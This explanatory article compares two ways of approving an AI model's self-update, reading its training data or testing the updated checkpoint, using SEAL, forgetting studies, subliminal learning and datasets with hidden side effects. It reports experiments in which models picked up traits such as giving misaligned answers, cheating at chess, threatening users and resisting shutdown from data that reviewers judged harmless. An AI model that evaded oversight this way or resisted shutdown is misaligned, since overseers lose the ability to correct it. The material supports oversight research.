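# Approving an AI self-update by testing the updated model or by reading its training data

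## The two ways to approve a self-update, shown on the SEAL system

A self-update is a change to an AI model's weights that the model itself proposes, usually by writing or choosing the data for its own further training. An overseer, who may be a developer, a safety team or perhaps a second model, then decides whether to approve the change. The overseer can decide by reading the proposed training data (data inspection), or by applying the update to a copy of the model and comparing the copy with the current model on the same tests (checkpoint comparison).

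Testing the updated model and reading its training data can lead to different verdicts. Training on true and inoffensive sentences can make a model worse at something else, and an updated copy can pass every test it gets despite having lost an ability that nobody tested. SEAL, a research system from MIT, is a good example to study because the data for one of its updates fit on a page and the update takes under a minute.

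### Weights, fine-tuning and checkpoints

A language model uses its weights, billions of numbers that encode information and patterns of behavior, to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a stretch of text. During training, an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to each token that actually came next. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model can use new information a user pastes into a conversation, but does not retain it for the next conversation.

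Fine-tuning continues training a model that already works, using a small, chosen set of texts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices that add a correction to them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. Here it means the copy produced by the proposed update, and the prior model is the model before that update. Because a checkpoint is just a file, an overseer can create and test one in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it has no users and cannot reach outside systems, and delete it if the results disappoint. The overseer also needs the prior model's results for comparison. A checkpoint that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly has improved if the prior model answered 50. If the prior model answered 70, the checkpoint shows a regression,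 meaning that it does worse at something the prior model did well.

Tests can mislead in two ways. If the update's author chose the training data by trying candidates against the test, a high score shows little, so the overseer wants a held-out evaluation, whose items played no part in producing, tuning or selecting the update. Tests can also miss changes outside their coverage, which is the range of behaviors and situations in which a change would show up in the results. For example, a quiz on the Amazon would not detect a change in the model's arithmetic, even if the quiz was held out.

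### How SEAL works

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL to let a model turn new material into lasting knowledge. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions attached.

The model reads a passage and is prompted to list its implications. This list is the "self-edit". A program splits the list into lines and fine-tunes a copy of the model on those lines and the passage, going through the material ten times. The paper writes this as θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the old weights, SE the self-edit, SFT supervised fine-tuning and θ′ the resulting checkpoint. The copy then answers questions about the passage, usually about five, without being shown the passage. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against a key, and the score becomes the reward.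 MIT News compares the self-edit to a study sheet that a student writes and then memorizes.

An outer loop uses the reward to train the model to write better study sheets, or self-edits. In each round, the model gets 50 passages and writes five self-edits for each. For every self-edit, the program trains and tests a temporary copy of the model three times with different random seeds, then averages the scores. It discards the copies and keeps the best self-edit for each passage. It then fine-tunes the model on those 50 self-edits so that future ones look more like them. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds.

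SEAL therefore already contains a narrow checkpoint test, which it runs hundreds of times per round. During the outer loop, it uses the test questions to pick the winning self-edit, so they cannot also serve as a held-out evaluation of that edit. For the final results, the team used 974 questions on 200 passages from a separate part of SQuAD. They measured accuracy both with a fresh copy of the model for each passage and with one copy trained on all 200.

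| Training material for the copy | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (prior model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications by the model before the two rounds | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications by SEAL after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone barely improved accuracy, while fine-tuning on restatements of its content improved it a great deal. The form of the restatement also mattered. When the prompt asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, accuracy in the single-passage setting was 49.4% before any reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds. A reader checking for truth and harm would see little difference between these datasets, so reading the data is a weak way to predict even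 whether it will teach the model what the passage says.

SEAL's other experiment gives someone reading the training data even less to judge. It uses puzzles from ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), each of which shows a few solved examples of a pattern on a grid and asks for the solution to a new one. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is much smaller. Its self-edit is a form with these settings: four switches for ways to multiply the examples, such as rotating or resizing them, a choice of which tokens count in training, a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and a number of passes. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 29 of the 40, or 72.5%, produced a copy that solved its puzzle. The success rate was 20% without the reinforcement learning and zero without any fine-tuning. The team had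 picked puzzles that the best human-designed settings could solve, so these results measure the model's skill at choosing settings and are weak evidence of how it would do on ARC in general.

Someone inspecting the training data there would read something like "basic augmentations on, the rest off, learning rate 0.00001, three passes", which contains no claims that could be true or false. The follow-up paper *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, though SEAL restricts it to training data and settings. An agent that alters its weights directly leaves no training data to read.

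### One passage through both approvals

One SQuAD passage is about the Trio Tribe of southern Suriname, whose members use handheld GPS devices and Google Earth to map their ancestral lands and strengthen their territorial claims. It also says that most tribes in the Amazon lack clearly defined boundaries, so commercial ventures can more easily target their land. Zweiger and colleagues print the self-edits that the model wrote for this passage before reinforcement learning, after one round and after two. They also print the answers from the copies of the model trained on those self-edits.

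Someone who approves updates by reading the training data would perhaps accept all three versions of the self-edit, with one correction. The version before reinforcement learning has two sentences, which say roughly that tribes can protect their lands with mapping technology and that clear boundaries keep commercial ventures out. A reader would have no reason to refuse it. The version after one round has five sentences, and a careful reader would stop at the one that recommends "clearing of boundaries" for indigenous territories. The intended phrase was presumably "clear boundaries", but taken literally the sentence recommends removing them. The version after two rounds has ten sentences, and several make claims that are not in the passage, about cattle ranching as a cause of deforestation, illegal gold mining, roads and dams. These claims are reasonable, but the reader has to know that from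 another source.

The tester asks three questions: what technology protects tribal lands, which tribe maps its land with GPS, and why some tribes use remote sensing. The copy trained on the ten-sentence version gets all three right, correctly naming the Trio Tribe in the second answer. The two copies trained on the shorter versions get only the last question right. One attributes the GPS mapping to the Kayapo and the other to the Yanomami. For the technology question, one copy returns an empty answer and the other returns "drones."

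The Kayapo and the Yanomami appear nowhere in the passage or in any of the self-edits. Even a careful reader of the training data would not have found those names, because the model supplied them from its existing knowledge. The Trio Tribe is missing from all three self-edits and appears in the training data only because the passage is included, so an overseer who receives only the self-edit does not have all of the training data.

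We can't tell whether the updates caused the wrong names, because the example does not include the prior model's answers. The prior model may have already given Kayapo as its answer. If so, the update failed to teach the model something, which is a much milder fault than damaging it.

The quiz can also miss errors. Its three questions do not cover ranching, gold mining or dams, so if the model had written something false about gold mining in its ten sentences, the copy could have learned it and still scored three out of three. The questions would also not reveal the odd sentence about clearing boundaries, which a reader can spot in seconds.

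### Forgetting

So far every copy started from the same prior model and had one thing to learn. But when an overseer approves self-updates one after another, each approved checkpoint becomes the prior model for the next update. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a sequence of eight passages, asking the model again about all the earlier passages after every self-edit. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL's reward does not discourage this decline, because the reward depends only on the questions about the new passage.

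A longer sequence went much worse. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied their own implementation of SEAL's updates to 100 SQuAD passages in a row. Before any updates, the model answered 28.17% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy on each passage right after that passage's update averaged 13.70%, and by the end of the sequence its accuracy on the earlier passages was 1.30%. The model had lost the new material and nearly all of its original ability to answer questions about those subjects.

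The mechanism does not require anything to be wrong with the data. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, on the sentences at hand. The weights that change also serve everything else the model knows. Suppose one plain training step on a sentence x moves the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x. To a first approximation the loss on some older fact y then changes by

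−η ∇L(y) · ∇L(x).

The older fact gets easier for the model if the two gradients point in similar directions, and harder if they point in opposite directions. Both gradients depend on the current weights but not on whether x is true.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, give the clearest numbers on how much training on true sentences can damage a model. They turned 1,000 trivia questions into statements of fact and trained models with 1.3 billion weights on them one fact at a time, each in many paraphrases. Then they tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut the score by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. Their own method, which updates only a few entries in a special memory layer, cut it by 11% and taught the new facts at least as well. The memory layer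 makes the model somewhat different, so the comparison with the other two methods is not exact. Still, someone who approved updates by reading the training data would have seen the same thousand facts each time, and would have had to give the same verdict on the update that cut the score by 11% as on the one that cut it by 89%.

Wang and colleagues report a similar contrast using a single architecture. Their update methods all train on the same stored implications but differ in which layers of the network they may change. When the model learned to choose the layers itself, under a reward that penalized forgetting, its accuracy on earlier passages at the end of the stream was 20.46% instead of 1.30%.

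Earlier work had already linked learning new facts to errors about old ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, and that their tendency to state falsehoods rises linearly as they learn them. The form of a new fact seems to matter more than what it asserts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model that learned that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented place had a code-like label, Loc_fcfb42, the mistakes did not appear, even with many new facts. Reading the training data can therefore help a reviewer who knows to look for city-like names, but that knowledge came from testing checkpoints.

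A tester can detect forgetting from the score on the new passage only late and unreliably. In the stream of 100 passages, that score ended up far below the untouched model's because the model had by then decayed so much that it could no longer learn properly. In milder cases, the score does not reveal the forgetting. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their system, with and without the penalty for forgetting. Their scores on new material were almost the same, 35.40% and 34.30%, while accuracy on the earlier passages was 20.46% with the penalty and 14.64% without it.

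In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues compared nine ways of training the part that chooses the layers. The one with the best score on new passages, 41.00%, had the worst retention, 27.30%. Retention for the others ranged from 42.20% to 74.40%. These retention figures are on a different scale from the study's main ones and can only be compared with each other. An overseer who picked the update by its score on new passages would have picked the one with the worst retention.

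### Testing for what was lost

The obvious repair is to put the old material into the test. Wang and colleagues do this in their reward, which has the form

reward = A − λ · mean(b − a).

Here A is accuracy on the new passage. For each earlier passage, b is the model's accuracy right after learning it and a is its accuracy now. The weight λ sets how much forgetting counts. Because b stays fixed, the comparison includes all the accuracy lost since the model learned the passage. If each checkpoint only had to match the previous one to within two points, a model could lose two points at every update and still pass each time.

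Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, turn the same idea into an approval rule. Their program, built on SEAL's code, tests each candidate update on questions from earlier updates before merging it. If the measured damage stays within a set limit, the program merges the whole update. Otherwise, it searches for the largest fraction of the update that stays within the limit, and rejects the update if even a tenth of it does too much damage. The overseer chooses whether to measure the drop in correct answers, the drop in the model's confidence in its own answers, or KL divergence, which is how far the model's token probabilities have moved.

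The choice of budget changed the decisions. Each budget led to 84 decisions over 12 runs of eight updates, since the first update in a run has nothing to forget. The budget on correct answers produced 43 full approvals, 41 reductions and no rejections, while the KL budget produced 60 full approvals, 15 reductions and 9 rejections. The models drifted by a similar total amount under both budgets, but the accuracy gains summed over the eight steps were 0.397 with the first and 0.154 with the second, or about five points per step against two. This is weak evidence that one measure is better than the other, because the standard errors often exceed those differences and there was no run without a gate for comparison. The results do show that measuring how much a model has changed is not enough to tell whether it has become worse.

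Even a test of old knowledge covers only the phrasings its writer included. *ForgetBench* (2026) is a benchmark that follows facts through a long series of edits to a model's weights. AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods it tests, keeps old facts very well by the usual measure, but accuracy drops substantially when the questions are reworded. A tester who reuses the original wording would report that the facts are safe. The results also confirm that testing too early is a problem, because methods that do well right after a single edit can still lose the fact after later edits.

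### What the reader must predict and what the tester must think of

The updated model is θ′ = U(θ, D, h), where θ is the prior model, D the training data, h the settings and U the training procedure. The reader can see all of D, including a single strange sentence in the middle, but the overseer wants to know how θ′ behaves. To infer that from D, the reader has to predict the outcome of U, which also depends on billions of numbers in θ that nobody can interpret by inspection, and on settings that may not be in the file. Such predictions miss forgetting and changes in behavior on subjects that the data never mention.

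The tester has θ′ itself and needs no theory of learning. For a test item i with score s, the tester computes

Δᵢ = sᵢ(θ′) − sᵢ(θ),

and a clearly negative value is a regression, whatever its cause and however innocent the data looked. But the tester has this only for the items in the suite. If every Δᵢ is zero, nothing follows about an item that nobody wrote.

Someone who reads the training data can misjudge the effect of text they have seen, while someone who tests the updated model can miss a problem by not asking about it. Spending more hours reading doesn't help the reader much, because they need a better theory of what training does. More tests would help the tester, as long as someone can think of them. The two methods also help each other. For example, a reader who notices claims about gold mining can give the tester a question about it.

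A middle option is to run the proposed data through the prior model before training on them. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned one text containing the word "vermilion" and then gave that color for human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the measurements the study took before training, the probability the model gave to the keyword best predicted this kind of spread. Computing it takes a single pass through the model and no update. It is still a prediction, tested mainly on single facts, but unlike reading the data, it uses the prior model's weights.

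### Costs

Reading a small update takes little effort. Someone can read the ten sentences about the Amazon in a minute or two without running anything, and rejecting them wastes no computing. The work grows with the amount of data. In the version of SEAL that trains on 200 passages at once, the model writes five self-edits per passage, so the reader would have to go through 1,000 documents and check claims in many of them against something other than the passage. A reviewing model could do this quickly, but the approver would then have to trust that model's judgment about what training will do.

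A tester has to fine-tune the model before testing it. Zweiger and colleagues report that training and evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and that one round of their outer loop, with 750 of these runs, took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors. Each run tests the model only on the new passage. If the tester also repeats every earlier quiz after each update, the second update requires two quizzes and the hundredth requires a hundred. Over a stream of 100 passages, that adds up to 5,050 quizzes, or about 25,000 answers to grade at five questions per quiz. Wang and colleagues needed between 50 and 110 minutes on one processor for a full evaluation of this kind. That is manageable for a model with seven billion weights and short factual questions. Larger models take more compute to train and test, and tests of long tasks take far more compute per item than trivia questions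 do.

Testing the updated model also requires someone to write the tests. SQuAD comes with questions for every passage, but most of the material a deployed model might learn from does not. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage. This is a sensible way to train on unlabeled text, but it would be a bad way to approve updates, because the model that wrote the training data would also decide what the overseer could find out about the update.

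## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

Someone reading SEAL's training data could at least see what each update was about. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait, such as a favorite animal or a habit of giving harmful answers, from training data that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and Nature published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The effect occurs mainly when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it start from the same weights, as they usually do in a self-update.

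### A preference for owls, taught with numbers

The researchers take a copy of an ordinary language model, the "teacher", and give it a trait, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before every conversation. In the main experiment, the prompt tells the teacher to love owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384", and a program discards every answer that breaks a strict number format. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists. The student never had the owl prompt. They then ask it questions such as what its favorite animal is.

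With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, a student trained on the teacher's numbers named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite, so training on lists of numbers doesn't by itself explain the change.

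The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code, and with a much worse trait, misalignment. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that gave harmful answers because it had been trained on insecure code, and had it write out its reasoning on math problems. They kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while the students of aligned teachers did not. Number lists from a misaligned teacher had a similar effect, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

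They then tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify the datasets, putting examples into a model's context to see if it would pick up the trait there, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. In an independent reproduction, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's number lists from control lists. It scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50.

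The data must contain information about the trait, or the student couldn't learn it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions that Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher's trait from its data with prompt optimization, an automated search over prompts. But that method involves running computations on a model, which is very different from reading the data.

### Why the starting weights matter

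When a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano wrote the numbers, a GPT-4.1 nano student acquired the trait and a Qwen2.5 student did not. If the numbers contained clues about owls that any reader could in principle notice, Qwen should have acquired the trait too. Transfer also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a common checkpoint early in their training.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs were. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in a form that takes only a few symbols. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs moves when each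 weight moves a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a training step that shrinks this gap changes the student's weights in the direction

JᵀJΔ.

The overlap between the student's update direction, JᵀJΔ, and the teacher's own change, Δ, is Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative because it is a square. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the training outputs, in which case the student doesn't move. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer its own J times Δ, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative.

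The theorem covers one small training step near the starting point. As Zhang and Chen stress, it doesn't guarantee that a full training run keeps moving the student toward the teacher's weights. Moving toward those weights also needn't change the student's answer to any particular question.

A small experiment with handwritten digits shows that the effect persists over many training steps. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to recognize digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its spare outputs also change because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates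 Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Although the students had never seen a digit, they recognized 55% of them on average, with single runs between 26% and 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. In a similar setup, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that students reached 75.16% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% when they didn't.

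Kitkana and Arora also measured how much each training step helped the student read digits. The help was tiny, but it came on 78% of the steps and added up. When they removed the helpful part from every step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the training loss curve looked the same as before. An overseer watching that curve could not have told whether the student had learned to read digits.

### What carries the trait, and how often it arrives

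The owl teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) largely explains this case. The teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student. Removing the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to an unprompted teacher brought the transfer back.

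The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. Most of the numbers are the same with or without the trait, and the signal is in the few positions where teachers with different biases would pick different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) estimates that five tokens in each sequence carry about 67% of the signal for owls and 71% for malicious answers.

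This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the four whose vectors could not steer the original model at all did not transfer either.

Open models show the effect unevenly. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In Qwen, the share of answers naming Donald Trump was 0.06% for the control student and 78% for the student of a teacher that favored him. But a few animals became less popular with Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the strength of the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA update, which sets the size of the small matrices it adds. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer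 at any rank. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Blank and colleagues also got no transfer with plain gradient descent, only with optimizers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam.

Calling the effect an "artifact" may be too reassuring, because a system that updates itself often has good reason to use LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the strong GPT-4.1 results depended on the same settings.

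### When a model writes its own data

A self-update meets the condition that teacher and student share weights almost by definition. But the teacher must also differ from the student, and a model that trains on text it wrote itself is its own teacher. In the formula above, Δ is then zero and so is the step. More exactly, the training gradient averages to zero if the model samples text from its own distribution and nobody selects among the samples. Training for many passes on a small file can still make the model overfit to particular sentences, but nothing pushes it toward a new preference.

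The control groups in these experiments test this case, because their students learn from an unmodified copy of themselves. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds two examples with traits more serious than a favorite animal. In one, a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated everyday questions. In the other, a teacher with a steering vector that made it cheat in a chess environment wrote lists of numbers.

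| What the test measures | Before training | After data from an unmodified copy | After data from a copy with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the cat as favorite animal (Li and colleagues) | 3.1% | 2.9% | 91.1% |
| Counts letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | 27.3% | 26.6% | 44.1% |
| Tries to cheat at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | 10.9% | at most 7.3% | 58.3% |

The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. The letter-counting students learned from plain text, and a version that restricted LoRA to the attention layers reached 59.8%.

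An overseer therefore needs to know how the copy that wrote the data differed from the copy that will learn from them. In SEAL the two copies differ in context, because only the writing copy sees the instruction to list implications. Most of what the learning copy gets from the writing copy is intended, but anything else in the writing copy's context could pass on unintended traits. When an agent writes training notes at the end of a long working session, its context may include a system prompt with a persona, a user's opinions and several web pages, and any of these could have the same effect as the owl prompt.

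In self-distillation, a related training method, one copy of a model (the teacher) sees the solution to a math problem, and another copy (the student) sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions. Information about the teacher's context can leak into what the student writes. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students trained this way wrote phrases like "the given solution" when they hadn't been given one, which a reader might notice. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) notes that a worked solution in the context can also change the teacher's predictions through its structure, notation and style, which would be harder to notice.

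Nobody seems to have tested SEAL's self-edits for subliminal transfer. The nearest evidence suggests transfer would be possible but weaker than with number lists. Blank and colleagues found the same steering mechanism when the teacher's task was to paraphrase text, which is close to what a self-edit does. Li and colleagues varied what the teacher biased toward cats wrote about. The student chose cats 90.8% of the time after training on number lists and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased model.

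The copies can also differ because of earlier tuning. Suppose an overseer rejects a checkpoint because of a bad habit and restores the prior model, but keeps some harmless-looking training data that the rejected checkpoint wrote. Training the restored model on that data would repeat the original experiment, with the rejected checkpoint as the teacher, and could bring the habit back even though the data passed inspection.

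A biased judge can pass on a trait even when the model that writes the training data is identical to the one that learns from it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented syllables or numbers. A judge scored each attempt, and training favored the higher-scoring ones. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, text type and animals, the student's preference moved toward the judge's animal, compared with an identical student whose judge preferred another animal. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, well within the range they found, changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several settings the animals that the student named didn't change. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect the student's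 answers. SEAL picks its self-edits by quiz score, which leaves little room for this kind of bias, but the risk is greater in a system that lets a model grade its own training data by its preferences.

An overseer who reads only the data learns almost nothing about these differences. One who also reads the prompt, the context and the name of the checkpoint that wrote the data may spot them within seconds, since the prompt can be as explicit as "You love owls." *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* also recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and training data come from. The overseer can also disrupt the signal, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys it. Shuffling would ruin a self-edit about the Amazon, but a model from another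 family could reword it. This defense is incomplete, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

Knowing where the data came from won't reveal a trait that the prior model already had. Comparing the updated model with the prior one won't reveal it either, because both would show it equally.

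### Finding the trait in the checkpoint

A tester who thinks to ask about animals can easily find the owl preference. Blank and colleagues used 50 questions, and a jump from 12% to over 60% would show up with far fewer. But a test suite made of SEAL's reading questions includes no question about animals, and few people would think to check for cheating at chess after an update on number lists. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize existing defenses because they all require knowing the trait, and instead search for a direction common to several weight updates.

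A broad test suite might still pick up something odd. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked their Qwen students for a favorite animal, the share of valid answers fell from about 99% to about 50%, and most of the invalid answers broke the requested format or stated the trait. Students of the politician-loving teachers refused fewer questions about politicians. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits can rise together, so a question on a related subject may be enough to reveal one. But the scoring has to count related answers, since Nief and colleagues note that students with a wolf preference often answered "wolverine" and students with a dragonfly preference often liked bees.

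A tester can also ask the right question and miss the trait because the system prompt differs from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% under no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The rate for the original model was 8.9%. A tester who used only Qwen's default prompt would have found no sign of the preference, so the test suite needs to include the training prompt as well as the prompts used in deployment.

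## Ordinary-looking datasets with side effects that readers fail to predict

Subliminal learning mostly depends on the model that writes the data and the model that trains on it having the same starting weights. A dataset can also change a model's behavior far outside the dataset's subject without this link. The cause is then the text's content or style, so one might hope that a careful reader would predict the change.

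### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment* also describes a second dataset, in which the user requests the code vulnerabilities for a purpose such as teaching security. Training on it caused no broad misalignment. A natural explanation for the difference is that an assistant who hides flaws in someone's code looks malicious, and a model trained on such examples learns to be malicious as well as to write flawed code.

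A reader who knows security would have rejected the first dataset because its code has obvious vulnerabilities. But that reader would have expected the trained model only to write bad code, and would probably have rejected the second dataset too. The datasets differ in what the user asks for, and only training on both showed how much that difference matters.

Showing the data to the prior model can also miss the side effect. An overseer could put some of the insecure code in a prompt, ask the model a moral question and check whether its answer becomes malicious. *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization* reports that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not in this kind of test, so the overseer would wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

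### A collection of 6,575 datasets

Insecure code at least looks bad. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, showed that data can look fine and still have side effects of this kind. The team, from the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 such datasets, where earlier work had produced only dozens. Each has about 150 questions and answers, and each makes a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, show one of eight behaviors more often. The model may:

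- bring up self-harm as a way to cope
- treat driving after drinking as normal
- threaten the user
- resist being shut down
- act as if it lived in the nineteenth century
- become distressed or angry under criticism
- push academic careers over industry
- side with a superior alien civilization against humanity

One of the drunk-driving datasets begins with questions about leftover rotisserie chicken, a missing jar of cumin and how to teach a child to carry the one. The answers are friendly and sensible. After training on this dataset, the model showed at least a trace of the behavior in 27 of 80 test responses, and told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". Three frontier models that had read the whole dataset all failed to pick its effect from a list of eight.

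The team found the datasets by automated search with a cheap model as judge, then rescored them with stronger models that the search had never used. This rescoring works like a held-out evaluation, since a long search can end up selecting datasets that exploit the judge's quirks. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed.

To measure elicitation, or how strongly a dataset brings out its behavior, the team fine-tuned the model and gave it 75 to 96 test prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it showed the behavior. For a dataset D and a behavior B, the elicitation score is the average

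E(B, D) = mean of J(x, y),

where x is a prompt, y the trained model's response and J the judge's score. A dataset stayed in the collection if its score was above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model and at least three responses scored above zero.

Most of the prompts don't mention the behavior. In the drunk-driving test, 48 of the 80 prompts are about things like planning a night out or enjoying a road trip, and an ordinary helpful answer scores zero. The prompts in an earlier version were requests for permission to drive after drinking, but any model that reassures users about everything scored high. Anyone testing a self-update could make the same mistake, because a question that names the behavior may measure agreeableness instead.

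Naturalness is a chess-style rating. A judge model picks which of two datasets looks more like real training data, and each dataset goes through 16 comparisons. Many datasets scored as high as a sample from Tulu 3, a real public dataset for training assistants, while the insecure code scored far lower. Single verdicts were unreliable, because when the judge had a clear preference and saw the same pair in both orders, its choice flipped 41.7% of the time. The ratings built from 16 comparisons were much steadier.

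Surprisingness measures how badly frontier models predict the effect from the data. In the multiple-choice version, three models each pick from the eight behaviors, and all three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. In the open-ended version, one model lists up to four likely side effects without seeing any options. Its best guess fully matched the real effect for 19% of the datasets and was unrelated to it for another 19%, and the rest fell in between.

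These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary update has a hidden side effect, because the search targeted data that mislead readers. Many of the effects are also small. One dataset, whose first rows cover *Pride and Prejudice*, router settings and photosynthesis, made the model threaten the user in 3 of 96 responses, all to users who had threatened it first. A test suite of polite requests would have missed this effect. Still, such effects do occur outside laboratories, and Ye and colleagues cite the business training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

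### How well people and models predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers and dropped four who missed the behavior in a dataset that displayed it openly. The remaining 21 each read eight datasets from a set of 64 that ranged from easy to hard, and chose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. They saw ten rows at first and could open all 150. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

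Readers were right in 63% of their 168 predictions, and guessing would have given 50%, because on average about half of the eight options were correct. The team discovered this after the study, when they trained the model twice more on each of the 64 datasets, ran all eight tests, and counted a behavior if it showed up both times. Every dataset caused at least one behavior besides its target.

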